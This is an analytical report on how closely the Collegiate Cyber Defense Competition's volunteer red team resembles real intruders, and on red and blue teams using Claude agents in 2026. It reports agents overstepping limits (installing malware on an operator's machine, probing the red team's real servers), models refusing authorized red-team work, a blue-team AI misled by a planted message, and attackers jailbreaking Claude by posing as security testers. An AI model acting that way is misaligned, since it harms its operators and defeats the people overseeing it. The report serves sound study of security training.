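A CCDC network is artificial mainly because it has so many openings at once, such as default passwords and unpatched flaws, and its defenders get so little time to close them. Credential abuse of all kinds, which includes much more than default passwords, was the first step in 13% of Verizon's breaches. Organizations took a median of 43 days to completely fix a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, while the students have a couple of minutes.

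The larger omission is ordinary users. Mudge noted on the Cobalt Strike blog in 2013 that CCDC gave attackers none to target, which made some features of his product useless there. Verizon found a human element, such as somebody falling for a trick, in 62% of breaches. Phishing was the first step in 16%, and pretexting in another 6%. In pretexting, the attacker tells the victim an invented story in a live conversation, often by phone, to get a password or a favor.

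Most of a CCDC company's employees are automatic checks. Magill, who captained the University of Central Florida team that won the 2024 national title, calls them "ghost" users in *CCDC*. The volunteers who play customers and employees may try to fool the students, but the students have no help desk coworker who might reset a password for a persuasive stranger. They therefore get little practice at finding out what a colleague has given away and to whom, which would probably be a large part of their jobs.

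### A network without a normal day

CISA's two tests suggest another skill that CCDC has trouble exercising. The red team used nearly the same methods at both organizations and eventually took full control of the Windows network and reached cloud email at each, but the defenders performed very differently.

Nobody at the government services organization noticed the red team. The security staff were getting thousands of false alarms, many marked as more serious than the alarms the red team was causing. They looked at some of the red team's alarms, but couldn't work out who owned the system involved or what it was for, and dismissed them. The red team read the security staff's email and recorded what they typed to check that it was still undetected.

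The water utility's staff isolated three phished computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, attributed this to the staff knowing what normal activity looked like and having the authority to act on anything else.

CCDC students have the authority to disconnect a server without waiting for approval, though they may lose points for it. But they can't learn what is normal in two days on a network that has no real employees and that an intruder entered in the first few minutes. They do better to treat everything unfamiliar as hostile, which works in a competition because so much of the unfamiliar activity is hostile.

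Suppose an alarm goes off for 90% of hostile connections and 1% of harmless ones. If half of the unfamiliar connections on a competition network are hostile, about 99 of every 100 alarms are real. If only one connection in 10,000 is hostile, as might be the case at a large company, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. These rates are invented, but any realistic alarm would have the same problem. A student who has learned to act on every alarm would soon be exhausted at the government services organization, and might well start dismissing real alarms too.

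Students also know that an attack is coming and when it will start, whereas security staff at a real company have to stay alert through months when nothing happens.

### Two days instead of two weeks

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs at the target companies.

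At least half of the intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for 14 days (336 hours) or longer, more than ten times the length of a contest that runs from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. the next day (32 hours). If those intruders had attacked a CCDC network and behaved the same way, the record would show only that the students hadn't found them by the end.

The volunteers' speed is easier to defend as realistic than the short schedule is. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, cites 2023 measurements by the security company CrowdStrike. Attackers took an average of 79 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, and the fastest took about seven. Qweary's cell took control of a whole Windows network in only 15 minutes, but the organizers had deliberately left that network poorly secured.

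Students don't experience the long wait that often follows a real break-in. A spy can enter a network, do nothing noticeable for three months, and then return through a route nobody has thought about since. Mandiant found that intrusions using Brickstorm, a stealthy backdoor, lasted an average of 393 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in is gone by the time anyone looks. CCDC's red teams recreate a little of this by erasing command histories, but students who save their logs elsewhere from the start could have a nearly complete record.

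### Where the likeness is strongest

The red team resembles real intruders more closely once it is inside. The shared-access team has a close counterpart in crime, where some groups specialize in breaking into companies and then pass their access to other groups that steal data or demand ransoms. According to Kutscher, the median time between the first entry and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred software during the original break-in, much as CCDC's opening attack installs implants for cells that will use them later.

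Access from an earlier intruder was the most common way in for ransomware attacks, accounting for 30% of the Mandiant cases where investigators could identify the way in, twice the share in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Criminals can also buy stolen passwords. Among ransomware victims whose passwords had already leaked, half had the leak within 95 days of the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). To the victim, an attacker who starts with a working password looks much like a volunteer who starts with the organizers' list.

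The volunteers and real intruders also use some of the same tools. Mandiant's investigators saw Mudge's implant Beacon more often than any other malicious program for five years in a row, before it fell to fourth in 2025. Students who learned to find Beacon at a competition could easily encounter it at work.

At the 2016 final, Borges controlled student machines through an ordinary IT management program, and real intruders have since moved toward this method. Verizon found that the use of such programs in complex intrusions grew by 240% in a year, while the use of backdoors and command-and-control software fell by 27%. A red team that spent all its preparation time on custom implants would become less realistic, although it would still give students plenty to find.

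Even the backdoor the organizers planted in 2013 has a real equivalent. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test in which the agency's red team got into a critical infrastructure organization through a backdoor another company had left after an earlier security assessment.

The volunteers also adapt to particular defenders. Magill's team, Central Florida, wrote a detection program called Red Baron, which ran to about 30,000 lines. Red team members at both the regional and the national final prepared ways to break it and searched the networks for it to identify the team. Magill suspected that the program did more to make the red team change its implants than to help the students find them. Skilled intruders also study defensive software, whereas a scripted attack would not have changed in response to it.

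The volunteers have less freedom than criminals to choose their targets. Criminal groups that try to break into many companies can abandon a difficult one, so a company benefits from being harder to enter than others. A CCDC cell attacks the same blue team all weekend, and may become more determined and inventive as the students defend better. In this respect, the volunteers are more like spies seeking a particular organization's secrets than criminals seeking money.

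### Sabotage and pranks

The destruction on the second day looks like the least realistic part of CCDC, and some of it is unrealistic. A ransomware group wouldn't accept squats as payment, play classical music during an attack, or wreck the same server repeatedly for four hours.

However, criminals now routinely attack a company's ability to recover. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied. Kutscher describes groups that delete backups and attack the systems that manage logins, so that victims must pay the ransom or rebuild. They also attack hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer, because disabling a hypervisor stops every machine running on it.

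Magill's team had a similar experience at the 2026 final. It was competing for first place in service uptime when the red team used hypervisor access that, by Magill's account, it had been given rather than gained by breaking in. The students reacted quickly, but about 30 minutes later they lost access to all their machines. Magill thought this was unfair because nobody had told the teams that the red team might start with such access, and because no other team seemed to have been shut out permanently. It probably was unfair as a contest, but it was fairly close to how ransomware attacks worked in 2026.

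The 2013 students who kept restoring snapshots that contained implants also had a realistic problem. Mandiant advises companies to restore systems in a separate, clean environment and check them there to avoid reinfection.

Some kinds of intruders are noisier than others. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion, because they needed to demand a ransom, compared with 14% of all cases. A red team that defaces a website is behaving somewhat like an extortionist at the end of an operation, and not at all like a spy trying to stay hidden.

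The resemblance also depends on which volunteers take part and how they choose to work. Magill found the operators who attacked Central Florida at the 2024 final "clever, quiet," and close to what one would expect from a state-backed group. At the 2026 final, the red team had unrestricted AI tools and overwhelmed Magill's team with simultaneous attacks on all its web applications. A researcher would have some justification for using the 2024 final as a model of espionage, but couldn't assume that the 2026 final was also suitable.

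Volunteers lose little if they are caught, which encourages them to try noisy things that a careful intruder would avoid. If students discover an operator's implant, the operator can ask a colleague for another way in, whereas a spy who is discovered may lose months of work and reveal tools that other victims can then look for. Magill asks red teams to be "stealthy and careful," but in the contest they have little reason to be when time is short.

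### Mudge's defense

Mudge answered complaints about realism by saying that CCDC is about finding and removing an intruder, so how the intruder got in matters less. In 2013 he wrote on the Cobalt Strike blog that real intrusions "start with the end user for a reason," because patches and firewalls stop the easy attacks. In his argument, the default password stands in for the employee who opens a malicious attachment. According to Magill, the Southeast regional goes further and lets the red team plant implants before the students start.

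CISA did something similar at the water utility. After the staff cut off the phished computers, the agency's red team switched to the "assume breach" model and continued from inside the network. It found a password in a readable file and eventually gained full control. If the test had ended with the first defense, the utility would have learned that its staff responded quickly but not that the password was exposed.

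Several skills that students practice for responding to a break-in were useful in CISA's tests. The red team found a route toward the utility's control network, which runs physical equipment, and got into the machine that guarded it. The team's implant didn't work there because the machine couldn't open connections to the internet, and the staff then isolated the machine. Mudge had advised the 2015 finalists to restrict outbound traffic in the same way. The team also forged logins that let it impersonate users across the network, as Qweary did at the 2026 final. Defenders who have dealt with a forged login are more likely to know that changing a single password won't prevent another.

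CCDC teaches students to investigate before they wipe a machine, a habit that might transfer badly to intrusions that have just begun. The utility's staff were right to isolate a phished computer within two minutes, when the attacker may have had no other foothold. Kutscher likewise urges companies to deal with minor infections at once, before a second group takes over the access. A graduate who had learned only from CCDC might spend half an hour studying the first computer while the attacker moved to a second. Good training would include both the early and late stages of an intrusion, and CCDC mostly provides the late stage.

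Mudge's defense works for much of the training. But the competition is designed to make an attacker's chance of getting in close to 100%, so a CCDC result can't help a company estimate its own chance of a break-in.

Time to detection in a competition is also a poor guide to time to detection in a real intrusion. It should be shorter because students know an intruder is present, the implants check in often and there are few innocent users to hide among, but longer because the students are inexperienced and don't know the network well. Nobody can work out the net effect without data from both settings, so a competition average of, say, three hours can't be multiplied by a fixed number to get an estimate for a bank.

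CISA's longer tests are a better source for that purpose. In one, described in a CISA advisory, the agency's red team entered a federal organization through a known flaw in an unpatched web server. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that nobody noticed for five months. The test covered only one organization, but its staff were doing their ordinary jobs on their own network, which no competition can imitate.

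Comparisons between teams may be more reliable than absolute times. If one student team finds an implant in two hours and another takes ten to find the same one, the first is probably better at finding implants, and some of that advantage should last after graduation. The comparison is least reliable when a team wins by a trick that depends on the artificial setting, such as blocking every unfamiliar address.

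### Exercises as experiments

Sommestad and Hallberg (2012) argued in *Cyber Security Exercises and Competitions as a Platform for Cyber Security Experiments* that exercises let researchers control conditions they can't control in real companies. Researchers could use these exercises to test whether a security measurement predicts anything, or how much a particular defense helps.

CCDC is unusually well suited to testing a defense because it starts with ten copies of one network, each with the same implants. Organizers could, for example, restrict outbound traffic for half of the teams at the start. With only five teams in each group, though, the difference between a strong red team cell and a weak one could easily hide the effect of the defense. Organizers would have to repeat the experiment over several seasons or rotate the cells among the teams.

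Detailed records of what attackers do are hard to produce. *Characterizing Attacker Behavior in a Cybersecurity Penetration Testing Competition* (Munaiah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) examines the 2018 final of the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition, where students act as the attackers, testing a fictional company's network and reporting its weaknesses. The paper reconstructs, in 44 events, how one team found and exploited seven vulnerabilities. It labels each event with terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods that companies also use to describe real intrusions.

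This gives researchers a common vocabulary for comparing an exercise with a real case, and CCDC's operators could describe their own work the same way. But one team and seven vulnerabilities show only that the method is workable. The attackers were also students, and no defenders were trying to remove them, so their choices probably resemble a hired tester's more than those of an intruder who has to hide.

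The clearest numbers come from Locked Shields, the NATO-affiliated exercise. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of C&C Channels with a Focus on the Locked Shields Cyber Defense Exercise* (Känzig, Meier et al., 2019) describes a program that recognizes command-and-control traffic. The study used network recordings that one defending team made in 2017 and 2018. About 99% of the connections the program flagged were hostile, and it caught more than 90% of the hostile ones. Had the team used the program in 2018, it would have found 10 of the red team's 12 command-and-control servers in the first hours.

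For a team preparing for Locked Shields, this is an excellent result. It also suggests that the red team's traffic had recognizable patterns. Real intruders come from many unrelated groups with different habits, and they hide in a much larger volume of ordinary traffic, so the same program could do much worse at a company. A defense that beats one set of volunteers two years in a row may be tuned only to their habits. CCDC teams that closely study Cowen's debriefs also risk learning only the habits of one red team.

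None of these three studies measured how closely an exercise attacker matches a real one, which would require recording both in the same terms. The comparison seems feasible, at least for which methods attackers choose and the order they use them in, because Mandiant and Verizon have records of real cases and the red teams have their logs.

### Attackers who use AI

The volunteers developed their methods before AI could do much of the work of an intrusion. Whether a red team without AI still resembles real intruders depends on how many intruders use AI and what they use it for.

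The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used Anthropic's Claude AI models to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malicious software. Only 6.5% had used the models to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, which CCDC's operators spend much of their time doing.

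Over the period, AI-assisted phishing declined by 8.6%, while the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. The share of account holders that Anthropic rated as at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Few were in the highest categories. Verizon, which worked with Anthropic on a largely overlapping set of 793 attackers, reported that fewer than 1% were rated high or critical.

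These data include only people who were caught using AI, so the figures can't show what share of all intruders use it. Anthropic also left out banned accounts it had too little information to assess. Attackers who ran an open model on their own computers wouldn't appear.

Most of the methods these attackers asked about were already well known. Verizon counted 55 known malicious programs that already used the typical method, and fewer than 2.5% of the methods were rare. A volunteer who has never used an AI model can therefore still show students nearly all of them.

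However, the variety of methods an attacker uses has become a poor sign of skill. The least skilled people in Anthropic's data used about 16 methods and the most skilled about 20. The more dangerous attackers stood out by building systems in which a model carried out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A red team therefore can't imitate a dangerous opponent just by adding more kinds of attack.

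The best-known use of such a system is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organizations. In congressional testimony that Lee summarizes, Logan Graham of Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work that previously needed people. Human operators stepped in only four to six times. The attackers got the model to help by breaking the attack into harmless-looking pieces and presenting it as ethical security testing, the kind of work CCDC's volunteers actually do.

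This attacker used 30 methods, similar to many medium-risk attackers in Anthropic's data, but the company gave it the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out because one group worked on so many targets in parallel and left so few decisions to people. In a CCDC cell, two to four people attack one network and make hundreds of decisions over a weekend. The cell may still be a good model of how a skilled person thinks inside a network, but it is a poor model of how many networks an intruder can attend to at once.

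The campaign also weakens Magill's complaint that AI made the 2026 red team less like a state-backed group. Anthropic said the attackers' system made thousands of requests per second, so at least one real state-backed group was no longer working at a human pace. Flooding a defender with activity is therefore no longer a sign of an amateur, though Magill is probably right that students learn little from being buried in automated attacks.

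A red team without AI was still realistic for 2025 as a whole. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant didn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI," and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organizational failures. Verizon's breach data also ends in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for new flaws.

When Verizon's analysts published the report in 2026, they were seeing early signs that AI was making it easier to find flaws and turn them into working attacks. They judged from data on accounts Anthropic had banned that AI's main effect so far was to automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect. They warned that this judgment might soon be out of date.

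Volunteers who work by hand are reasonable models of what intruders do, but increasingly poor models of how often intruders try. A person who has failed at the same firewall for two hours gets tired or goes to help a colleague. Students who defend against such a person learn to hold out for an afternoon, but the companies that hire them may need to hold out against an attacker that can keep trying for weeks with little effort.

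## Adding AI agents to a human red team

In spring 2026, volunteer red teams used Claude at CCDC's Northeast, Pacific Rim and Western regionals and at the national final. At all of these events except the Northeast regional, they used agents that could run attack tools themselves. People still chose the targets and could interrupt the agents at any time.

### A locksmith and eight agents

Qweary brought Swarnam, a set of eight Claude agents, to the Western Regional on March 27 and 28. Swarnam runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets its models run commands and edit files. One agent coordinates the others, which specialize in jobs such as surveying a network, getting into machines or keeping access. The operator names a target, describes the goal in as much detail as they like, and decides how much the agents may do without asking.

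The agents coordinate through shared files instead of exchanging messages. In *Building Swarnam* (2026), Qweary explains that each agent reads the files relevant to its job, does its work, records the result and stops. The files cover the state of every target, the passwords the red team has collected, the persistence mechanisms it has planted and the methods the students have already caught. Letting the agents talk freely would have cost more than Qweary could afford, and they might have strayed into one another's jobs.

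The first version took two days to build because Qweary adapted an earlier set of agents that helped with writing software. Qweary then refined the agents' instructions using recordings of network traffic from past Western Regional competitions, which showed how the organizers tended to lay out networks and choose passwords. Veteran volunteers remember such habits from year to year, but Qweary was in a first season and learned some of them from the recordings.

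At the regional, the agents' attacks ranged from trying default passwords to breaking into one machine and using it to reach the one Qweary had asked for. The agents were slower than intended because only the coordinator could use the attack tools, so it had to run them for each specialist in turn and pass back the results.

Even so, Qweary filed more than 30 reports of successful attacks on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 over an entire event in the past. After that day, an organizer told the red team to report only findings that were new, creative or especially damaging.

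### What the reports measure

Thirty reports in a day is at least three times Qweary's earlier rate, but several things besides the agents had changed. The network had nearly twice as many scored services as the season's earlier invitationals, so there was more to attack. Qweary also had most of a season's experience by then.

Operators can also write reports much faster when their agents keep a log, so some of the increase may reflect better reporting. Three times as many reports doesn't mean that the red team broke into three times as much. The additional reports help the organizers as long as they can read them all.

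Four of the eight students on the red team used Swarnam and four didn't, which allows a rough comparison. Qweary called the difference in output "immense" and wrote that everyone who used or watched the agents agreed. But Qweary gives no figures for either group and doesn't explain how students ended up in each group. Qweary spent much of the first day helping students set up Swarnam, and some gave up on it partway through. Both groups also worked in a free-for-all where operators shared access, so a break-in by one group could help the other.

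Qweary also had a stake in the result, having built Swarnam to test a theory that AI on both sides would widen the attackers' advantage and having asked Anthropic to pay for the red team's use of Claude. Qweary is frank about what went wrong, but this is one participant's account of a busy weekend, not a controlled trial.

Better evidence may exist. Two Anthropic fellows told Cal Poly Pomona that they wanted to measure how much the models help experienced users and beginners, and that they had compared people, people with AI and the model alone. To collect the data, the organizers routed sponsored use of Claude on both sides through a logging server. The red team's connection to that server worked badly on the first day, so the organizers let the team connect to Claude directly. Qweary was also running some agents through a personal account. The logs therefore probably have gaps on the day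 of the 30 reports.

### A suite in Las Vegas

The volunteers The Star describes at the national final in April had far more experience than Qweary. Borges had agents work on dozens of machines in parallel and planned the next stage of the attack while they did the repetitive part.

Then one of Borges's agents began installing malware on his own computer, apparently to find out what the malware could do. Borges laughed and called it "absolutely the worst idea I have ever heard."

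In the same suite, Cowen and Anderson were attacking a blue team made up of AI agents. They had Claude Code organize and carry out their attacks, and sometimes went out for food while it worked. Once, while they were getting lunch, an agent noticed that a blue team had loaded new software onto a machine. It found the program's default password in a database, broke in and shared the password with the other agents.

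Any competent operator could have done this, but only by looking at the right machine after the defenders installed the software and before they changed the password. A cell of two to four people watching a whole network will miss many such openings. Agents that check constantly should catch more of them, and this is probably the clearest advantage they gave the red team in 2026. But this is a single success that a reporter happened to hear about, and nobody has published how often the agents missed an opening or wasted an hour.

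By the middle of the first day, Qweary, who was in another cell, found that one set of agents couldn't keep up with the work and started a second. Qweary had the first set write the second set's instructions to prevent collisions. That evening, Qweary used the day's records to revise how the agents delegated work and kept their shared files.

The agents' attacks were too obvious for an intruder who needed to stay hidden. A colleague posted a sample of the traffic that the students had recorded from Qweary's cell, and it was one badly formatted request after another, each slightly different from the last. Qweary joked that the agents had picked up their operator's habit of trying things until something worked. Because the students were recording every packet, the requests also helped fill their disk.

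The students don't mention AI in their account. UT San Antonio placed sixth, so it was apparently the team that Qweary's cell attacked. Its captain recalled having to rebuild the team's login systems from scratch while business tasks kept arriving. She said the team needed better network monitoring and tighter separation between parts of its network, which it would also have needed against an entirely human red team.

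### From operator to supervisor

For Qweary, the greatest benefit was organizational. Because the agents recorded what they had done on each machine, Qweary could hand a colleague a working login or finish the last step of somebody else's attack. Several operators can also share one set of files, which lets them claim groups of machines, use passwords that colleagues found, and check whether the students have already caught a method before trying it again. Red teams had wanted this for years and had built tools such as Traphouse to get part of it.

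*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that teams using AI solved challenges faster on Hack The Box, a hacking practice site, but that the top human team solved more of them.

As agents take over more of the typing, the operator's attention becomes the scarce resource. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent needs a decision every ten minutes and each decision takes the operator two minutes. Five agents then take up all of the operator's time. With eight, the operator must either approve some actions without reading them or leave about three agents waiting at any moment. Any operator who keeps adding agents will reach such a limit, though better agents raise it.

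The volunteers in Las Vegas dealt with this mainly by giving their agents narrow tasks. Cowen told the New York Times reporter that the agents were only as good as the people using them, and he and Anderson kept theirs on what the reporter called "a tight leash." An operator who has tightly limited what an agent may attempt doesn't have to watch every step, and the agents apparently kept working during a trip to buy sandwiches.

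Giving agents narrow tasks doesn't prevent every mistake. Qweary's agents were doing the right job on the right machine when they failed to erase their command history, and Qweary found out only by watching the screen. Borges said that it is very easy to ask agents to do something, but hard to work out how to get them to do it the way he wants.

Operators can also limit the damage in advance. Qweary gave Swarnam full access to a cheap old laptop, but regularly wiped it before and after competitions. If an agent infects a computer like that, the operator loses some time. An agent that attacked something outside the competition would be a much bigger problem, particularly if nobody was watching it.

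### What a beginner can do

RAND, an American research organization, has better evidence on what agents offer people with no training. In an earlier study of chatbots, it gave novices and technical users, some with a background in security, up to eight hours to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find. The best chatbots of August 2025 made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles.

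In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each puzzle in under an hour, and solving the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

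The improvement is very large, but the models were newer and also worked as agents instead of chatbots, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. RAND also didn't repeat the experiment with novices operating the agents. It inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same result, which seems reasonable for puzzles that needed so little guidance.

The students at the Western Regional had a harder time. Qweary found that those new to agents often didn't know how to redirect them when something went wrong, and that written instructions couldn't fix this during an event. Qweary later wished for a day or two to train the students beforehand.

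The two findings are compatible. A puzzle stays the same until somebody solves it, and the solver knows immediately when it is solved. On a live network, the defenders may have just closed the route an agent is trying, and a beginner may be unable to tell whether to wait, change the instructions or give up. Discussing their own test, Sperisen and colleagues argue that puzzles and undefended networks are becoming too easy to be informative, and that future evaluations should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

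They also saw one AI model build on progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. This is worrying for CCDC students because teams often remove only part of an intrusion, and an agent may be able to continue from whatever they missed.

Agents may also help beginners get results more than they help them learn. Qweary thought the students who worked by hand perhaps gained deeper knowledge and skills than those who used Swarnam, and saw the same danger in relying on it personally. A red team needs people who can tell when an agent is wrong, and most of its experts learned to do that through years of manual work. If newcomers skip that work, red teams could end up running more agents with fewer people able to supervise them.

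All of this describes the models of spring 2026 and should be cited with that date. The New York Times report in The Star concluded after the April final that AI couldn't yet match seasoned professionals or even the most promising students. By December, two newer OpenAI models had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). The network had no active defenders, but a red team using these models in the 2027 season would probably still need to correct them less often than the spring models.

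### Refusals, blocked accounts and bills

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with attacks, and the models sometimes refuse work that the organizers have authorized. At the Western Regional, one of Qweary's sessions began refusing all red team tasks. Because of the refusals and the connection trouble, some students went back to less effective methods or their personal accounts. At the national final, Qweary reports, agents working for several cells repeatedly refused to touch the simulated controls of a water treatment plant. Anthropic also flagged Qweary's account on the first night for violating its terms, and cleared it by morning.

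Anthropic's caution is understandable. Its study covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking, and the spies who used Claude in 2025 had presented their work as security testing. A volunteer asking for help breaking into a mail server looks much like a criminal asking for the same help. The caution can also hinder defenders. In July, the security newsletter tl;dr sec described an incident in which two Claude models refused to analyze the logs of an attack for the people investigating it.

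Refusals by AI agents make a competition less fair because they don't affect every red team cell equally. If one cell loses its agents for an afternoon, the students it is attacking have an easier time. Anyone using the event to measure skill also needs to know which attacks the agents refused, because a water plant that nobody attacked otherwise looks the same in the record as one that students defended well.

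Cost is another limit. Anthropic gave each student team at the Western Regional $100 of Claude use and at first offered the red team $100 in total. Qweary asked for about $100 per red team member, and Anthropic increased its contribution. At that rate, the 30 or so people who eventually took part would have needed about $3,000, close to what the Northeast red team spent on Claude. RAND's $20 for a whole set of puzzles is a poor guide to the cost of running agents for two days against people who keep undoing their work.

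At the Pacific Rim regional, two red team volunteers saw Swarnam working and immediately bought Claude subscriptions with their own credit cards, which made Qweary uncomfortable. Qweary had released the agents for free, but they depended on one company's paid service. If good results require such a service, students assigned to a well-funded cell will face a harder competition than the others.

### When the defender is also AI

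Anthropic entered a blue team of Claude agents at both the Western Regional and the national final.

| | Western Regional, March 2026 | National final, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defending agents | 30 to 40 | Up to 32 |
| Position | 5th of 9 | 7th of 11 |
| Student teams that finished below it | 4 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Attackers | About 30 volunteers, shared among all teams | Cowen and Anderson, with Claude Code |
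| Source | Qweary | The Star |

A year before the regional entry, Anthropic had entered Claude in the same regional, where it came sixth of nine. Qweary was therefore wrong to believe that the later entry was the first all-AI blue team in a live, sanctioned competition. Qweary may still be right that this was the first such event where both sides used several agents against each other.

The AI team's placements are hard to interpret. At the regional, it had no thermal printer, camera or hydroelectric control panel because its setup couldn't support them, so it couldn't do everything the organizers asked, but it also avoided the red team's attacks on the panels. At the final, two founders of the national red team attacked it with their own AI agents, and it might have placed differently against another red team cell.

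At the regional, the agents kept fewer services running than most student teams. They did better on injects, and Qweary thought they had submitted more responses than all the other teams combined. The organizers judged more than half of those responses nonsensical, made up or incomplete. The rest could still have outnumbered any single student team's responses, unless the agents were answering the same tasks repeatedly.

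On the second day, the organizers asked every team to print a message. The AI team used its ordinary printer to print a letter to the red team, signed "Claude," in which it boasted that it never slept and listed the intrusions it had found. The list included the address of a server the AI team believed was the red team's command and control.

The red team replied that the address was wrong and suggested that Claude look more closely at its own services and files. Right afterwards, another operator took down the AI team's router. When the router came back, the agents began restoring services but then shut them down, apparently to search for the implants the red team had hinted at. The agents eventually corrected this, but many services were slow to recover.

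Qweary saw this as an example of a known weakness, in which a hostile message leads an AI system to act against its own interests. That is probably right, although the router failed at nearly the same time, which could also have confused the agents. The agents' records might settle the question.

People fall for deceptive messages too. At the national final, one red team cell posed as customers or employees on a company's internal chat and got its student opponents to hand over a username and password. But in a team of eight students, somebody might object before the others switch off a website that earns points. Agents running on the same model may be more likely to all fall for the same lie, though one incident can't establish that.

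The agents also broke the rules by scanning and probing the red team's real servers. The national rules punish this with immediate disqualification, but according to Qweary, the organizers at the regional "had to have a talk" with the AI team instead. Students know that the attacker's servers are off limits even when investigating them would help. Whoever sets up a team of agents has to build in that limit and check that the agents follow it, because tracing an intruder can easily turn into attacking one.

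The red team changed its tactics when it faced an AI defender. Its members wrote messages meant to mislead a language model, and someone urged the agents to "point the space laser" at another team.

The student teams' use of AI gave the attackers another target. An operator known as Vyrus got into every team's router, found the keys to the Claude accounts that Anthropic had provided, and used them to read everything the teams had asked Claude during the competition. An intruder can learn from a team's questions to an AI assistant what the team has noticed and what it is struggling with, so students had good reason to keep such conversations off the network they were defending.

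### The 2027 season

As of early December 2026, NCCDC doesn't appear to have published AI rules for 2027. The 2026 rules on internet use and student-written software don't mention AI, but they would affect its use. Students may use only online resources that are free and open to every team. Any tool they write must have been public for at least three months and can't rely on cloud services outside the competition.

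Read strictly, these rules would keep students from using a paid AI subscription or agents they had built on one. Regions can make local exceptions, and the Western Regional's sponsored accounts at least gave every student team the same allowance. These limits don't apply to the red team, so Qweary could use agents that were three weeks old, while a blue team with the same idea would have had to wait until the next season. The national rules also exclude exhibition teams from the rankings, so an AI team entered as one can't take a place from students.

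Other student contests have more explicit rules on AI. UMassCTF (2026), the University of Massachusetts contest, set up an "Old Fashioned" division that bans autonomous agents but allows chatbots as learning aids. The division offers no prizes because the organizers feared they would encourage cheating. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* goes further, arguing that beginners lose the motivation to learn when their peers can have a chatbot solve a challenge in one go.

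Banning AI agents would make CCDC less realistic each year, because its red team is supposed to resemble real attackers, who increasingly use AI. Organizers could instead give each red team cell the same budget and models, require operators to log what their agents do, and reserve some hours for operators working without agents. Students would then face both human and AI-assisted attackers, and their scores would depend less on which cell had the best agents.

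Professional exercises are already moving toward AI agents. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia added them to Crossed Swords, its training exercise for offensive operations, in November. Within CCDC, Qweary mentions talk of using Swarnam to supplement the red team in regions that can't find enough volunteers. That could help at an event like the invitational with 45 blue teams, if the few volunteers who turn up have time to watch the agents.

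## Replacing the volunteers with an automated attacker

A regional competition that couldn't find volunteers would need an automated attacker. Organizers could use a fixed script, a planner that chooses among prepared actions, or an AI agent that works out its own steps.

### Scripts, planners and agents

A fixed script runs the same actions in the same order on every network. CCDC's red teams already use scripts for the opening attack, where speed and equal treatment matter most. But if a student has changed a password that the script relies on, that part of the attack fails and the script doesn't adapt. Students who have seen the script once can also prepare for it.

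A planner can recover from some failures because it chooses each action from a prepared set, based on what it has found so far. The best-known planner is Caldera, from MITRE, the American nonprofit that also maintains the ATT&CK catalog. According to *AEGIS*, Caldera works from profiles that people configure by hand. A similar program, Lore, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to carry out its attacks, but people have to add each new attack manually. A planner therefore runs out of options once the students have blocked all of its prepared actions.

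Some cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which defenders train, include automated attackers. *SCORPION Cyber Range* (Nespoli, Albaladejo-González et al., 2024) describes a Korean military range whose red agents have an extensive list of ATT&CK techniques. The paper's own range, SCORPION, also supports attacking and defending sides, and it can adjust an exercise to the student by giving fewer resources for the next challenge to those who solve one easily and more to those who struggle. Teachers and students rated SCORPION 4.57 out of 5 for usefulness, but they did so after watching a video demonstration, so the rating is poor evidence that the adjustment helps anyone learn.

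An AI agent doesn't have to follow a fixed list, so it can look for a flaw that nobody prepared or change its plan when a password stops working. The drawback is that two runs from the same starting point may go in different directions.

| Attacker | Repeats | Adapts | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Exactly, if the networks are identical | No | By timetable, to the minute |
| Planner with prepared actions | Closely, if students respond alike | Within its list | By rules on when each action becomes available |
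| AI agent | Roughly, with differences between runs | Widely | By instructions it may not follow, or limits on its tools |

Organizers can also combine an agent with a script. For example, the agent could find an attack before the event, and the script could then repeat it on every network.

### Letting a language model write the attack

AEGIS does the first half of that. The Singapore Armed Forces built it because preparing an attack by hand takes a long time. For the 2025 Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX), experts spent up to 30 person-months preparing two attack paths for a three-day scenario. An attack path is a chain of break-ins that leads from outside the network to a chosen target.

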